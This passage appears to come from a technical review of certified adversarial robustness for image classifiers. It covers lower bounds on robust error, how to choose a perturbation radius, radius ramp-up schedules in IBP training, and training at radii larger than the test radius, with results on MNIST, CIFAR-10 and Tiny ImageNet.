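Once r is large enough for differently labelled images to conflict, every classifier must make some robust errors. Bhagoji, Cullina and Mittal (2019), in *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness from Optimal Transport*, calculate the minimum number for two classes by pairing inputs, as in the example. They take k images from each class, link every pair of differently labelled images within 2r of each other, and find the largest number m of linked pairs that share no image. Any classifier makes at least one error on each of these m pairs, so its robust error is at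 least m/(2k). By a classical theorem on matchings, some classifier attains this value. The calculation assumes nothing about the shape of the distribution, but the result holds only for the images used.

The bound was computed on 2,000 training images from each of classes 3 and 7 in MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10. For ℓ∞ perturbations, it was almost always zero at radii below 0.5. At 0.5 it jumped to 50%, because a uniformly grey image is within 0.5 of every other image.

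With ten classes, considering pairs of images is no longer enough, because three images from three classes can all conflict with one another. *Characterizing the Optimal 0-1 Loss for Multi-class Classification with a Test-time Attacker* (Dai, Ding and colleagues, 2023) replaces the matching with a linear program that gives each image a probability of correct classification and requires these probabilities to sum to at most 1 over any group of differently labelled images whose balls share a point. The larger groups matter little at moderate radii. On CIFAR-10 at a Euclidean radius of 3, the paper reports 3 million conflicting groups of three images and 10 million of four, none of which changed the bound.

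They also compared the bound with the best certified networks on a public leaderboard, again for Euclidean perturbations. On MNIST, these networks had 27% error at radius 1.52 and 44% at 2.0. On CIFAR-10, they had 60% error at radius 1.0 and 80% at 2.0. The bound was zero in all four cases.

García Trillos, Jacobs and colleagues (2024), in *An Optimal Transport Approach for Computing Adversarial Training Lower Bounds*, propose using such bounds to choose a training radius, which takes less computation than training a network at every candidate radius. They use 100 images per class in their experiments and suggest that a radius is too large to train at if the bound reaches 20% there. This test can rule out radii that are far too large, but it can't help anyone choose between 2/255 and 8/255 on CIFAR-10, because the bound is zero up to about 27/255.

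### The bound from Bayes error

Zhang and Sun (2024), in *Certified Robust Accuracy of Neural Networks Are Bounded due to Bayes Errors*, arrive at much lower ceilings. The Bayes error is the error of the best possible classifier when some inputs could belong to more than one class. One of their examples is a photograph that looks like a cat but could show a dog from behind. They compute a ceiling on certified accuracy in three steps:

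1. Estimate how densely each class fills the space of images. For real datasets they use kernel density estimation, which puts a smooth bump on every known image and adds the bumps up.
2. Average each class's density over the perturbation ball, because a robust classifier has to extend an image's label to the whole ball. Averaging can increase the overlap between classes but never reduce it.
3. Give each point to its most probable class. Count as errors all the probability within r of a border between classes and, elsewhere, the probability that belongs to the less likely classes.

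On Moons, an artificial two-dimensional dataset with a known density, the averaging raises the Bayes error from 8.54% to 9.24% at radius 0.15. The resulting ceiling on certified accuracy is 85.72%, and a network trained with SABR reaches 84.24%. For Fashion-MNIST at radius 0.1, the ceiling is about 75% and the network reaches 73.78%. For CIFAR-10 at 2/255, the ceiling is 67.49% and the network reaches 60.12%.

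For CIFAR-10 at 2/255, class separation allows 100% accuracy on the images measured, but the Bayes-error calculation allows only 67.49%. Without the bumps, the calculation would also give 100%, because step 3 would find errors only where images of different classes lie within 3r of each other, which is 0.024 at this radius, and the closest pair is 0.212 apart. (The exact condition for a conflict is 2r. The formula perturbs each input twice, so for classes between 2r and 3r apart it can put the ceiling below what a classifier could achieve.) *Adversarial Risk via Optimal Transport and Optimal Couplings* (2019) shows the same sensitivity in matching bounds on error, which stay at zero on the raw images even for large radii and rise as the Gaussian noise added around each image widens.

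The disagreement is about whether real, ambiguous images exist between the known ones. Zhang and Sun argue that they must, because photography and compression lose information, and note that human annotators gave differing labels to over a third of the CIFAR-10 images in one relabelling project. But labelling disagreement also limits clean accuracy, and Zhang and Sun estimate the ordinary Bayes error of their two image datasets at only 3.1% to 5.2%. It is hard to believe that a change of two brightness levels out of 255 raises the unavoidable error on photographs to more than 30%, when changes that small barely affect people's judgements.

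Experimental results also cast doubt on the 67.49% ceiling. The adversarially trained network in *CTBENCH* kept 72.41% accuracy under attack at 2/255, five points above a limit that is supposed to hold for every classifier. A stronger attack might find more errors, so this doesn't refute the ceiling, but it suggests that 67.49% is an estimate that depends on a density model rather than a firm limit. The true limit is probably somewhere between the two bounds. Nobody can yet calculate it, because closed forms for the optimal robust classifier exist only for two or three classes and the general case remains open, according to *Certified Robustness from Approximate Gaussian Mixture Structures in Pretrained Latent Spaces* (2026).

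If the Bayes-error figure were right, certified training on CIFAR-10 at 2/255 could improve on the certified accuracy of the MTL-IBP network in *CTBENCH* by only 3 percentage points. Under the separation bound, it could improve by 36 points at 2/255 and 65 at 8/255. The same bound leaves room for 72 points on Tiny ImageNet at 1/255, but only 2 on MNIST at radius 0.1 and 6 at 0.3. Much of the CIFAR-10 gap at 8/255 comes from errors on unperturbed images, since the network trained for that radius has a clean accuracy of only 54.28%.

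### Choosing a target

Neither bound determines a radius, so the target has to be based on the disturbances expected in use. For 8-bit images, 1/255 is one brightness level. Rounding to whole levels causes an error of at most half a level, so a radius of 1/255 more than covers it. A radius of 8/255 is about 3% of the full range, and 0.3 on MNIST is about 76 levels. For other sensors, the radius is the largest expected error divided by the range of readings that is scaled to 0–1. For example, a thermometer that is accurate to half a degree, with readings scaled from 0–50 degrees, needs a radius of 0.01. If the inputs come from sensors of different precision, a single radius suits them all only if each input is first rescaled by its own error.

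The choice of norm matters as much as the size of the radius. An ℓ∞ ball allows every value to move by the full radius at once, in the worst possible combination. Independent sensor noise will almost never do this. A ball of radius 8/255 also excludes some harmless changes, such as brightening a photograph by ten levels. *Adversarial Robustness Curves* (Göpfert, Göpfert and Hammer, 2019) gives the general conversion between norms. With d input values, an ℓ∞ ball of radius r contains some changes of Euclidean length up to r√d, but it contains all changes of a given length only if that length is at most r. For a CIFAR-10 image at 2/255, the two lengths are 0.43 and 0.008. Switching between the two norms only rescales the horizontal axis of a linear classifier's curve, but it can change the shape of other classifiers' curves.

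A radius that suits one dataset can be impossible on another. No two MNIST digits of different classes conflict at radius 0.3. In the German Traffic Signs sample of Risse and colleagues, even the most isolated image is only 0.62 from a sign of another class, so at radius 0.31 every image conflicts with at least one other. Conflicts in that sample begin at about 9/255, just above the 8/255 routinely used for CIFAR-10. Distances also vary within a dataset. In the CIFAR-10 sample, the distance from an image to the nearest image of another class ranges from 0.27 to 0.70.

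## How the radius is ramped up during training

Certified training usually starts at radius zero and gradually raises the radius to the training radius over tens or hundreds of epochs, because deep networks trained at the full radius from the first step often learn nothing. When Gowal and colleagues trained networks this way on MNIST at radius 0.4, none exceeded 11.35% accuracy. The test set contains 1,135 ones among its 10,000 digits, so a network that classifies every image as a one gets exactly this score, and it is perfectly robust but useless.

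### Exploding bounds

In an untrained network, IBP's boxes grow enormously from layer to layer. Kaiming initialization, a standard way to choose the starting weights of a ReLU network, draws each weight from a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 2/n, where n is the number of inputs to each unit. Each unit adds up n terms with random signs, which mostly cancel, so the typical size of the values stays about the same from layer to layer.

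Half-widths go through the absolute values of the weights, so nothing cancels. The mean absolute value of a Gaussian weight is √(2/π) times its standard deviation, which here is 2/√(πn), and a unit adds up n such terms. The ReLU then halves the average width. This follows from symmetry: an interval around c and its mirror image around −c are equally likely, and the parts of the two that survive the ReLU add up to the width of one. A layer followed by a ReLU therefore multiplies the average width by

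½ · n · 2/√(πn) = √(n/π) ≈ 0.56√n.

A convolutional layer with 3×3 filters and 64 input channels has n = 576, which gives a factor of 13.5. The table shows how a perturbation of 8/255 changes through five such layers.

| After layer | Total growth | Half-width of the box |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (input) | 1 | 0.031 |
| 1 | 13.5 | 0.42 |
| 2 | 183 | 5.8 |
| 3 | 2,480 | 78 |
| 4 | 33,600 | 1,050 |
| 5 | 455,000 | 14,300 |

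The ordinary values stay near 1 throughout, so the bounds contain no useful information about the prediction. The radius would have to be about 0.0000022, less than a thousandth of one brightness level, to bring the final half-width down to 1.

*Fast Certified Robust Training with Short Warmup* reports measured factors that match the formula, from 2.9 for n = 27 to 102 for n = 32,768. Both sizes occur in CNN-7, the seven-layer convolutional network that most recent papers use. The factors for its six hidden layers multiply to about 20 million. Several earlier papers used Xavier initialization, which gives smaller weights and a factor of only 0.25√n. Switching plain IBP from Xavier to Kaiming raised its verified error on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 from 67.01% to 68.07%.

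### How training gets stuck

Training can fail when the boxes start out wide, even though gradient descent on the certified loss ought to narrow them. A network with a single hidden unit and no ReLU, which computes the score u(v·x) and predicts its sign, shows why. Suppose x has 100 features, each with mean 0.5 for one class and −0.5 for the other. Training starts with u = 1, 55 entries of v at +1 and 45 at −1. For an input at its class mean, the correct class leads by 10 × 0.5 = 5, and IBP's half-width at radius r is 100r.

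At radius 0.2 the worst-case lead is 5 − 20 = −15. Gradient descent can improve it by shrinking u or by raising the entries of v. The gradient has size 15 for u but only 0.3 or 0.7 for each entry of v. With small steps, u reaches zero before any entry of v has moved by more than 0.03. The output is then zero for every input, so v has no effect on the loss. Moving u away from zero in either direction would widen the box by more than it increased the lead. Training is stuck at u = 0, even though a network with u = 1 and every entry of v at +1 would have a worst-case lead of 50 − 20 = 30.

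At radius 0.02 the initial worst-case lead is 5 − 2 = 3, so gradient descent increases u instead. The entries of v keep rising until all are positive, and from then on the worst-case lead stays positive at any radius below 0.5. The radius can then grow to 0.2 without a collapse. A one-layer classifier can't get stuck this way, because its certified loss is convex, so gradient descent can reach the lowest loss from any starting point.

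### Linear and smoothed schedules

Gowal and colleagues raise the radius linearly and lower κ, the weight on the clean loss, at the same time. Their CIFAR-10 run has 100,000 steps:

1. Warm-up, 5,000 steps. The radius is 0 and κ is 1, so this is ordinary training.
2. Ramp-up, 50,000 steps. After a share s of this phase, the radius is s times the training radius and κ is 1 − s/2.
3. Final phase, 45,000 steps. The radius stays at the training radius and κ at ½.

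Halfway through ramp-up, the radius is half its final value and the certified loss has a weight of a quarter. Gowal and colleagues found that slowly lowering κ, the weight on the clean loss, gave higher clean accuracy, but they describe only the radius schedule as necessary.

Most recent work instead uses a smoothed schedule, in which the radius grows exponentially for the first quarter of ramp-up and linearly after that. The main CIFAR-10 run in *Fast Certified Robust Training with Short Warmup* has one epoch of warm-up, 80 of ramp-up (20 exponential and 60 linear) and 79 at the full radius. The learning rate drops by a factor of five at epoch 120 and again at epoch 140, well after the radius stops growing.

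The arithmetic above suggests why a slow start helps. In the five-layer example, a linear ramp to 8/255 over 50,000 steps passes the radius of 0.0000022 at step four. An exponential ramp takes as many steps to go from 0.000001 to 0.00001 as from 0.001 to 0.01, so the network has time to narrow its boxes while the radius is still tiny.

Another approach is to use tighter bounds during ramp-up. CROWN-IBP, which combines IBP with the straight-line bounds of CROWN, gives the tighter bounds most of the weight at first and shifts it to IBP as the radius grows. This brought little benefit on the 160-epoch schedule, where CROWN-IBP's verified error at 8/255 was 66.93%, compared with 67.01% for plain IBP. A faster variant of CROWN-IBP did worse than plain IBP.

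### Shortening the ramp-up

Morawiecki, Śmieja and colleagues (2019), in *Fast and Stable Interval Bounds Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*, tested how fast the radius can grow. They trained a small MNIST network at radius 0.4 and raised the radius 2.5 times faster than Gowal and colleagues had. Plain IBP did not converge, and the interval bounds in the hidden layers never stabilized. When they added a loss term that sums the squared differences between upper and lower bounds over all layers, the verified error fell as expected.

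Training can be slow even with the original schedule. On CIFAR-10 at 4/255, the clean error of a large IBP network soon fell to about 20%, but its verified error stayed at 100% for more than 100 epochs. With the added term, verified error declined steadily. Ramp-up on CIFAR-10 lasted 150 epochs in these experiments, so the plateau reflects slow progress during ramp-up more than a failure of the finished network. At 8/255, verified error after 100 epochs was more than 20 percentage points lower with the added term. The two methods were broadly comparable by the end of training, so the term mainly made training faster and more stable.

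A network can lower a penalty on absolute widths just by shrinking all its values, which does not make any image easier to certify. *Fast Certified Robust Training with Short Warmup* notes this problem for its own width penalty and relies on batch normalization to prevent it.

### Initialization, normalization and two regularizers

The changes proposed in that paper aim to make a much shorter ramp-up work. (Its title uses "warmup" for what is here called ramp-up.) The initialization draws weights with standard deviation

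σ = √(2π)/n.

The mean absolute weight is then 2/n, so the growth factor is ½ · n · 2/n = 1 and the average width stays constant. For n = 576, the weights have a standard deviation of 0.0044, compared with 0.059 under Kaiming initialization.

These weights are 13.5 times smaller than Kaiming's, so the ordinary values also shrink by a factor of 13.5 at every layer. In a network without biases or normalization, this rescaling does not change any certificate. The initialization can, however, keep the loss and its gradients from starting out in the thousands. Its benefit should therefore be modest by itself, which is consistent with the experiments.

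Batch normalization subtracts the mean of each unit's values over a batch of images and divides by their standard deviation, then applies a learned scale and shift. Earlier certified networks used it in some layers or not at all, whereas the paper puts it after every convolutional and fully connected layer except the last. It helps mainly by reducing the number of inactive units, whose upper bound before the ReLU is zero or less. These units output zero throughout the perturbation ball, so their boxes have no width. IBP training makes many units inactive. Without normalization, 90.6% of the units in a CIFAR-10 network trained at 8/255 were inactive and 7.4% were active throughout the ball. With it, the shares were 75.9% and 21.3%, and verified error fell from 69.91% to 65.58%. A shorter ramp-up worsens the imbalance between inactive and active units.

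Two regularizers act during warm-up and ramp-up:

- The tightness regularizer compares the average box width Δᵢ at layer i with the width Δ₀ at the input. Each layer adds max(0, ½ − Δ₀/Δᵢ), up to a constant factor, so the penalty is zero until a box is more than twice as wide as the input box.
- The balance regularizer compares the contributions of active and inactive units to the mean and the variance of each layer's interval centres. It adds a penalty when either ratio is below ½ or above 2.

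Their common weight is λ₀(1 − r/e), where r is the current radius and e the training radius. It reaches zero at the end of ramp-up, after which only the certified loss remains. On CIFAR-10, values of λ₀ between 0.1 and 2 all gave verified errors between 65.4% and 66.9%, so the result is not very sensitive to λ₀.

The next table shows clean and verified error on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, averaged over five runs. The short schedule ramps up the radius over 20 of its 70 epochs, and the long one over 80 of its 160.

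| Components | Clean error, short | Verified error, short | Clean error, long | Verified error, long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain IBP, no normalization | 59.33% | 70.18% | 57.08% | 69.43% |
| Normalization in every layer | 58.72% | 69.88% | 53.80% | 67.01% |
| Normalization and initialization | 58.93% | 69.60% | 54.59% | 67.63% |
| Normalization and both regularizers | 58.79% | 69.29% | 52.45% | 66.34% |
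| All of them | 56.64% | 68.81% | 51.72% | 65.58% |

On the long schedule, adding the initialization to normalization alone makes results slightly worse, but adding it helps when the regularizers are also present. According to the paper, batch normalization may undo part of the initialization by rescaling each layer. Normalization lowers verified error by 2.4 points on the long schedule but only 0.3 on the short one.

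Even with all the changes combined, going from the short schedule to the long one lowers verified error by 3.2 points, about as much as for plain IBP with normalization. But the changes make very long schedules unnecessary. The best 160-epoch run reached a verified error of 65.03%, whereas earlier IBP and CROWN-IBP runs took 2,000 to 3,200 epochs to reach 66.6% to 68.4%. Training took about 2.6 hours on one graphics card, roughly a twentieth of the computation for the 2,000-epoch run.

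### What the convergence theory proves

Some networks provably need no ramp-up at all. Wang, Shi and colleagues (2022), in *On the Convergence of Certified Robust Training with Interval Bound Propagation*, analyse training at a fixed radius from random starting weights. They prove that, with high probability, the network ends up with every training example correctly classified and certified by IBP. The theorem applies under these conditions:

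- The network has two layers, ReLU activations and a very wide hidden layer, and it separates two classes.
- Training changes only the first layer. The output weights keep their random starting values of +1 or −1, up to a common scale.
- Training follows gradient flow, an idealized gradient descent with infinitely small steps, on the logistic loss.
- No two perturbed training inputs, taken from the balls around different examples, point in exactly the same or opposite directions.
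- The radius is below a limit that shrinks as the data grow.

The guarantee covers radii of at most a constant times δ²λ₀²/(d^2.5 n³), where d is the number of input values, n the number of training examples and δ the permitted probability of failure. The quantity λ₀ (unrelated to the regularizer weight above) measures how well the randomly initialized network can adjust its outputs on different examples independently. For a dataset the size of CIFAR-10, with d = 3,072 and n = 50,000, the denominator is about 7 × 10²². The guaranteed radius is therefore far below any that researchers use, unless the unstated constant is enormous.

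Above the limit, the theorem gives no guarantee however wide the network is, whereas comparable theorems for ordinary training need only enough width. Wang and colleagues think this may reflect a limitation of IBP, but a missing guarantee doesn't prove that training fails. The theorem also assumes fixed output weights, which rules out the collapse in the single-unit example, where the output weight shrank to zero. It supports the idea that a small enough radius is safe from the start, but it doesn't establish how fast to raise the radius in a deep network.

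### Recent evidence on length and clean loss

The best ramp-up length appears to depend on the method and the dataset. Kaulen and colleagues searched over many training settings at once, including ramp-ups from 10 epochs to three quarters of the run. For the small-box method SABR, ramp-ups longer than those in earlier work gave better results on CIFAR-10, and shorter ones gave better results on Tiny ImageNet. For MTL-IBP on CIFAR-10 at radius 2/255, part of the improvement came from more warm-up epochs.

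Kaulen and colleagues also found that dropping the gradual shift in weight from the clean loss to the certified loss had been a mistake. *Fast Certified Robust Training with Short Warmup* and *CTBENCH* both trained IBP with κ = 0 throughout, which puts all the weight on the certified loss. That loss equals the clean loss at radius zero, so training still moved gradually from one to the other, but only as the radius grew. In the new search, the starting and final values of κ were among the most important settings for IBP in every benchmark. Good configurations often had larger κ values than usual, and longer warm-up and ramp-up. Kaulen and colleagues call the gradual shift crucial for CROWN-IBP.

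If the final value of κ is above zero, the clean loss remains part of the training loss until the end, so the final value can directly shift the balance towards clean accuracy. The starting value and the length of the ramp-up affect only how training reaches the final loss. The search varied all three together with the learning rate, the optimizer and other settings, then estimated how much of the variation in accuracy each setting explained, which is weaker evidence than changing one setting at a time.

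### Letting certified accuracy set the pace

A fixed schedule raises the radius regardless of the network's certified accuracy. *BernBRS*, whose networks use learned polynomials in place of ReLUs, instead uses a feedback rule for German Traffic Signs and CIFAR-10. The radius starts at a tenth of its target. After each epoch, training multiplies it by 1.25 if certified accuracy on 2,000 test images is at least 80%, and by 0.8 otherwise. The radius can't exceed the target or fall below a hundredth of it.

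One increase and one decrease cancel exactly, since 1.25 × 0.8 = 1. Eleven successful epochs in a row raise the radius from its starting value to the target, and eleven failures in a row lower it to the minimum. Certified accuracy can't exceed clean accuracy on the same images, and fully connected networks like these rarely come near the 80% threshold on CIFAR-10. The paper's weakest CIFAR-10 network has a test accuracy of 48.2%, so the rule may have kept the radius at its minimum for this dataset. For the largest target, 0.004, that minimum is 0.00004, or about a hundredth of a brightness level.

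A threshold relative to the network's current clean accuracy would avoid this problem, and separate validation images would keep the test set out of training. The paper uses a linear ramp on MNIST and doesn't compare the two schedules on the same dataset, so it provides no evidence that feedback improves the result.

### Stability or a different final network

What happens before training reaches the full radius can change the final network's accuracy, even when training doesn't collapse. In the CIFAR-10 results above, with normalization in every layer and the long schedule, adding the new initialization and regularizers reduced the clean error from 53.80% to 51.72% and the verified error from 67.01% to 65.58%. These differences are several times the variation between runs. Neither version collapsed, and both had the same architecture and spent their last 79 epochs minimizing the same loss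 at the same radius.

The effect of ramp-up length alone is harder to isolate, because the long CIFAR-10 schedule also has 30 more epochs at the full radius. The Tiny ImageNet experiments in the same paper isolate it better, because they compare 10 and 20 epochs of ramp-up within a total of 80. The longer ramp-up lowered clean error by 0.2 to 1.3 points in all six IBP comparisons, which covered three architectures with and without the new techniques. Verified error changed by less than 0.3 points in either direction. This suggests that a longer ramp-up slightly improves clean accuracy with almost no loss of certified accuracy, though each figure comes from a single run, and CROWN-IBP showed no consistent pattern.

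Ramp-up length can also distort comparisons between training radii. If both ramp-ups last 80 epochs, the radius grows by an average of 0.025/255 per epoch when the target is 2/255 and 0.1/255 when it is 8/255. The network trained for 8/255 has to adapt four times as fast, which may explain some of its lower accuracy. Kaulen and colleagues follow earlier practice and train for 160 epochs at 2/255 and 260 at 8/255, which only partly makes up for the difference. Tuning the ramp-up separately for each training radius would make the comparison fairer.

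## Training at a larger radius than the test radius

Researchers often use a larger radius in the training loss than the one at which they later certify the network. The extra margin can raise certified accuracy on new images but tends to lower clean accuracy. The training factor is the training radius divided by the test radius.

### Factors in common use

In IBP training, the practice goes back to Gowal and colleagues, who remark that higher training radii produce robust models that generalize better. In their MNIST sweep, the best ratio of training radius to test radius was 2 for tests at 0.1 and 0.2, about 1.3 at 0.3 and 1 at 0.4. The ratio may have fallen only because 0.4 was the largest training radius they tried. On CIFAR-10 and SVHN they fixed the ratio at 1.1 in advance, which gave training radii of 2.2/255 and 8.8/255 on CIFAR-10. They mention this in an appendix but describe the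 training and test radii as equal in the main text.

*Towards Stable and Efficient Training of Verifiably Robust Neural Networks* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2019), which introduced CROWN-IBP, kept these settings, training at 0.4 on MNIST and 2.2/255 on CIFAR-10. *Fast Certified Robust Training with Short Warmup* used the same MNIST radii but trained on CIFAR-10 at the test radius. On MNIST, its improved IBP reached a verified error of 2.05% at a test radius of 0.1 after training at 0.2, and 6.90% at 0.3 after training at 0.4. The paper lists no matching results for training at the test radius alongside these, so they don't show how much the larger training radius contributed.

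The verified error of the large MNIST network that Gowal and colleagues trained at 0.4 rises by 2.8 points between radii 0 and 0.2, by 3.6 between 0.2 and 0.3, and by 6.8 between 0.3 and 0.4. Testing this network at 0.3 therefore avoids the steepest part of its curve. Training at 0.4 raises clean error only slightly, since the network they trained at 0.2 for tests at 0.1 has a clean error only 0.6 points lower. This is a little surprising, because 0.4 is above 0.37, the radius at which the perturbation regions around the closest differently labelled MNIST training images start to overlap. No network can be robust on all the training images at 0.4, but too few pairs are that close to have much effect.

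Not every training method benefits from a larger training radius. In the same sweep, adversarial training also did best at a factor of 2 for tests at 0.1 and 0.2, but COAP did best at a factor of 1 for tests at 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3. The COAP network trained at 0.1 has a verified error of 3.01% at that radius, while the one trained at 0.2 misclassifies 3.22% of the unperturbed images. Verified error is never lower than clean error, so the second network must have a higher verified error at 0.1 than the first.

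An experiment by Zhang and colleagues suggests a cause. They trained a small MNIST network while raising the radius from 0 to 0.3 over 60 epochs. With COAP, the second layer's weights did not grow, and at a radius of about 0.2 they began to shrink slightly and verified error began to rise. With CROWN-IBP, the weights kept growing and verified error did not rise significantly. Zhang and colleagues conjecture that COAP regularizes the network too strongly at large radii. If so, training at a radius larger than the test radius would make the problem worse.

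### Why margins shrink on new images

The usual explanation is that training leaves many training images with certified radii only slightly above the training radius. Once the correct class has a comfortable worst-case lead at the training radius, the loss is close to zero, and certifying the image at a larger radius barely reduces it further. Certified radii tend to be smaller on new images, because some of what the network has learned is specific to the training images. A network that only just meets the target radius in training therefore misses it on the test set. *Fast Certified Robust Training with Short Warmup* accordingly describes the larger MNIST radii as a way to mitigate overfitting.

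The next table uses invented certified radii to show the effect for a test radius of 0.10. A zero marks a misclassified input.

| Training radius | Inputs | Certified radii of ten inputs | Correct | Certified at 0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | Training | 0.12, 0.12, 0.11, 0.11, 0.11, 0.11, 0.10, 0.10, 0.10, 0.10 | 10 | 10 |
| 0.10 | New | 0.12, 0.11, 0.10, 0.09, 0.09, 0.09, 0.08, 0.08, 0.05, 0 | 9 | 3 |
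| 0.13 | New | 0.15, 0.14, 0.13, 0.12, 0.12, 0.11, 0.11, 0.10, 0, 0 | 8 | 8 |
| 0.20 | New | 0.21, 0.20, 0.19, 0.18, 0.16, 0.15, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 6 | 6 |

The network trained at 0.10 classifies nine new inputs correctly but certifies only three, because five of the others fall short of the test radius by 0.02 or less. Training at 0.13 yields five more certificates, with one fewer correct prediction. Training at 0.20 makes the certified radii larger than the test requires, and the network misclassifies four inputs.

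If every margin shrinks by s between training and test images, the accuracy-radius curve moves left by s, and certified accuracy at the test radius falls by about s times the steepness of the curve there. On the MNIST curve above, a shift of 0.01 lowers certified accuracy by about 0.7 points between radii 0.3 and 0.4 but only about 0.14 points below 0.2. A larger training radius helps if it moves the steep part of the curve beyond the test radius.

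Something similar happens to the features in the Gaussian model, where the best classifier subtracts the radius from every mean and sets negative results to zero. Suppose the means are estimated from 2,500 examples, each with a standard error of 0.02, and 100 features have a true mean of 0.08. At r = 0.1 all of these features should get zero weight, but about 16 will have estimates above 0.1 and keep some weight. Subtracting 0.12 instead reduces this number to about two, but it also shrinks the weights of useful features. For a feature with a mean of 0.15, the typical weight falls from 0.05 to 0.03.

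If overfitting is the problem, other remedies should also work. Mao and colleagues found that networks trained with published settings often overfit strongly, so they raised an ℓ1 penalty on the weights until training and validation results roughly matched. For methods such as MTL-IBP, they also averaged the weights over training. An ℓ1 penalty has a similar effect to a larger training radius, since in a linear classifier the radius is the coefficient of an ℓ1 penalty. A network with a well-tuned penalty may therefore need less extra radius, and a factor copied from an older paper that used no such penalty may be too high.

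### The bend near the training radius

If many margins lie just past the training radius, accuracy should start to fall faster there. Risse and colleagues plotted four curves for a method that combines adversarial training with a penalty that pushes decision boundaries away from the training images. They saw such a bend in the curves for the MNIST and Fashion-MNIST networks, at about the training radius of 0.1. They report no bend for the CIFAR-10 and German Traffic Signs networks, trained at 2/255 and 4/255.

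Risse and colleagues say only that the bend could be a sign of overfitting to the chosen radius. They worry that training might move the boundaries just far enough to put the data beyond the threshold, which would give a low robust error at that radius and little robustness past it. Their caution is justified because they plot only one network per dataset for this comparison, so they don't show whether the bend would move if the training radius did. The curves also come from attacks rather than certificates.

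A bend can also appear on the training images, because the loss stops rewarding larger margins, so it is not by itself evidence of the overfitting that a larger radius is meant to cure. Plotting the curve for both training images and new ones would show whether margins shrink on the new images, since the bend would then come earlier. A factor slightly above 1 can help most where this happens and the curve is steep.

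### A test with adversarial training

For some time the best controlled evidence came from adversarial training. In *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples*, Gowal, Qin and colleagues (2020) trained CIFAR-10 networks at 1, 1.1 and 1.2 times 8/255, with and without 500,000 additional images, and attacked all of them at 8/255.

| Training radius | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Clean accuracy, extra data | Accuracy under attack, extra data |
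|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8/255 | 84.85% | 50.80% | 90.93% | 58.41% |
| 8.8/255 | 82.13% | 51.65% | 90.16% | 58.72% |
| 9.6/255 | 83.60% | 51.81% | 89.39% | 58.77% |

The larger factor raises accuracy under attack by 1.0 point with the ordinary training set but only 0.4 points with the extra images. This fits the idea that the extra radius compensates for overfitting, since more data leaves less overfitting to correct. But the evidence is thin, because the figures at 8/255 are averages over ten runs, with a standard deviation of about a quarter of a point in accuracy under attack, while those for each larger radius come from the better of only two runs. Larger radii brought no similar gain for TRADES, a variant that penalizes differences between the predictions on clean and attacked images. The paper suggests that TRADES may already be managing the trade-off with clean accuracy, and it calls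 the topic largely under-explored.

### Factors from the 2026 search

Much more evidence is now available for certified training. Kaulen and colleagues used an automatic search to choose the factor, between 1 and 2, together with all the other training settings, and kept the configurations with the best combinations of clean and certified accuracy. For each configuration they list for three methods, the next table gives the factor, followed by clean and certified accuracy in per cent.

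| Test radius | Method | Highest clean accuracy | In between | Highest certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | IBP | 1.248 (75.26, 54.29) | 1.025 (71.40, 55.54) | 1 (69.18, 55.99) |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | SABR | 1.144 (83.10, 60.03) | 1.547 (81.96, 64.11) | 1.527 (79.90, 64.49) |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | MTL-IBP | 1.079 (81.54, 62.82) | 1.174 (79.87, 64.54) | 1.168 (79.10, 64.61) |
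| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | IBP | 1.008 (62.20, 28.33) | 1 (56.87, 32.83) | 1.467 (50.98, 35.35) |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | SABR | 1.457 (59.12, 28.68) | 1.481 (58.12, 31.55) | 1 (54.93, 34.96) |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | MTL-IBP | 1 (58.82, 32.55) | 1 (55.03, 34.72) | 1.102 (51.87, 35.74) |
| Tiny ImageNet, 1/255 | IBP | 1.403 (34.24, 20.79) | 1 (32.12, 21.60) | 1.027 (31.92, 21.82) |
| Tiny ImageNet, 1/255 | SABR | 1.463 (42.27, 23.13) | 1.267 (42.10, 27.42) | 1.777 (40.61, 28.86) |
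| Tiny ImageNet, 1/255 | MTL-IBP | 1.294 (39.80, 30.45) | – | 1.295 (39.75, 30.67) |

In 17 of these 26 configurations, the training radius is at least 5% above the test radius, so the practice is useful well beyond MNIST. The old default of 1.1 is often too low, especially for SABR. On Tiny ImageNet, the new MTL-IBP configurations differ from earlier ones mainly in using a factor of about 1.3 and a smaller weight on the IBP loss. The new networks beat the one in *CTBENCH* by almost four points of clean accuracy and about three points of certified accuracy.

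Six configurations have a ratio of training radius to test radius of exactly 1, the lowest value the search allowed. Some of them might have done better with a training radius below the test radius.

### Why the factor doesn't follow certified accuracy

The factor does not consistently rise from left to right in the table, even though a larger training radius usually lowers clean accuracy and raises certified accuracy. At the right-hand end, it is highest for IBP at 8/255 but lowest for IBP at 2/255 and SABR at 8/255. The other settings change too, and several of them also affect the balance between clean and certified accuracy.

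With IBP, the most important of these is the weight on the certified loss, 1 − κ. The next table gives its value at the end of ramp-up. (The calculation treats the listed end value of κ as a multiple of the starting value, which is how Kaulen and colleagues set up the search.)

| Test radius | Training radius | Final weight on certified loss | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
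| 2/255 | 2.50/255 | 0.11 | 75.26% | 54.29% |
| 2/255 | 2.05/255 | 0.49 | 71.40% | 55.54% |
| 2/255 | 2.00/255 | 0.82 | 69.18% | 55.99% |
| 8/255 | 8.06/255 | 0.28 | 62.20% | 28.33% |
| 8/255 | 8.00/255 | 0.50 | 56.87% | 32.83% |
| 8/255 | 11.74/255 | 0.54 | 50.98% | 35.35% |

At a test radius of 2/255, the weight on the certified loss starts low and grows more than sevenfold from the first network to the last, while the training radius falls to the test radius, which makes that loss easier. At 8/255, the first gain in certified accuracy comes with a higher weight at almost the same training radius, and the second comes with a much larger training radius at almost the same weight.

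SABR has a similar complication, because the box it propagates is a set fraction of the training radius. At a test radius of 8/255, three networks train at 1.457, 1.481 and 1 times that radius, with fractions of 0.305, 0.336 and 0.5, so their boxes have half-widths of 3.6/255, 4.0/255 and 4.0/255. The third network thus trains on boxes as large as those of the second, even though its training radius is a third smaller. It also has a longer ramp-up, and its attack takes five steps instead of one and searches a smaller region.

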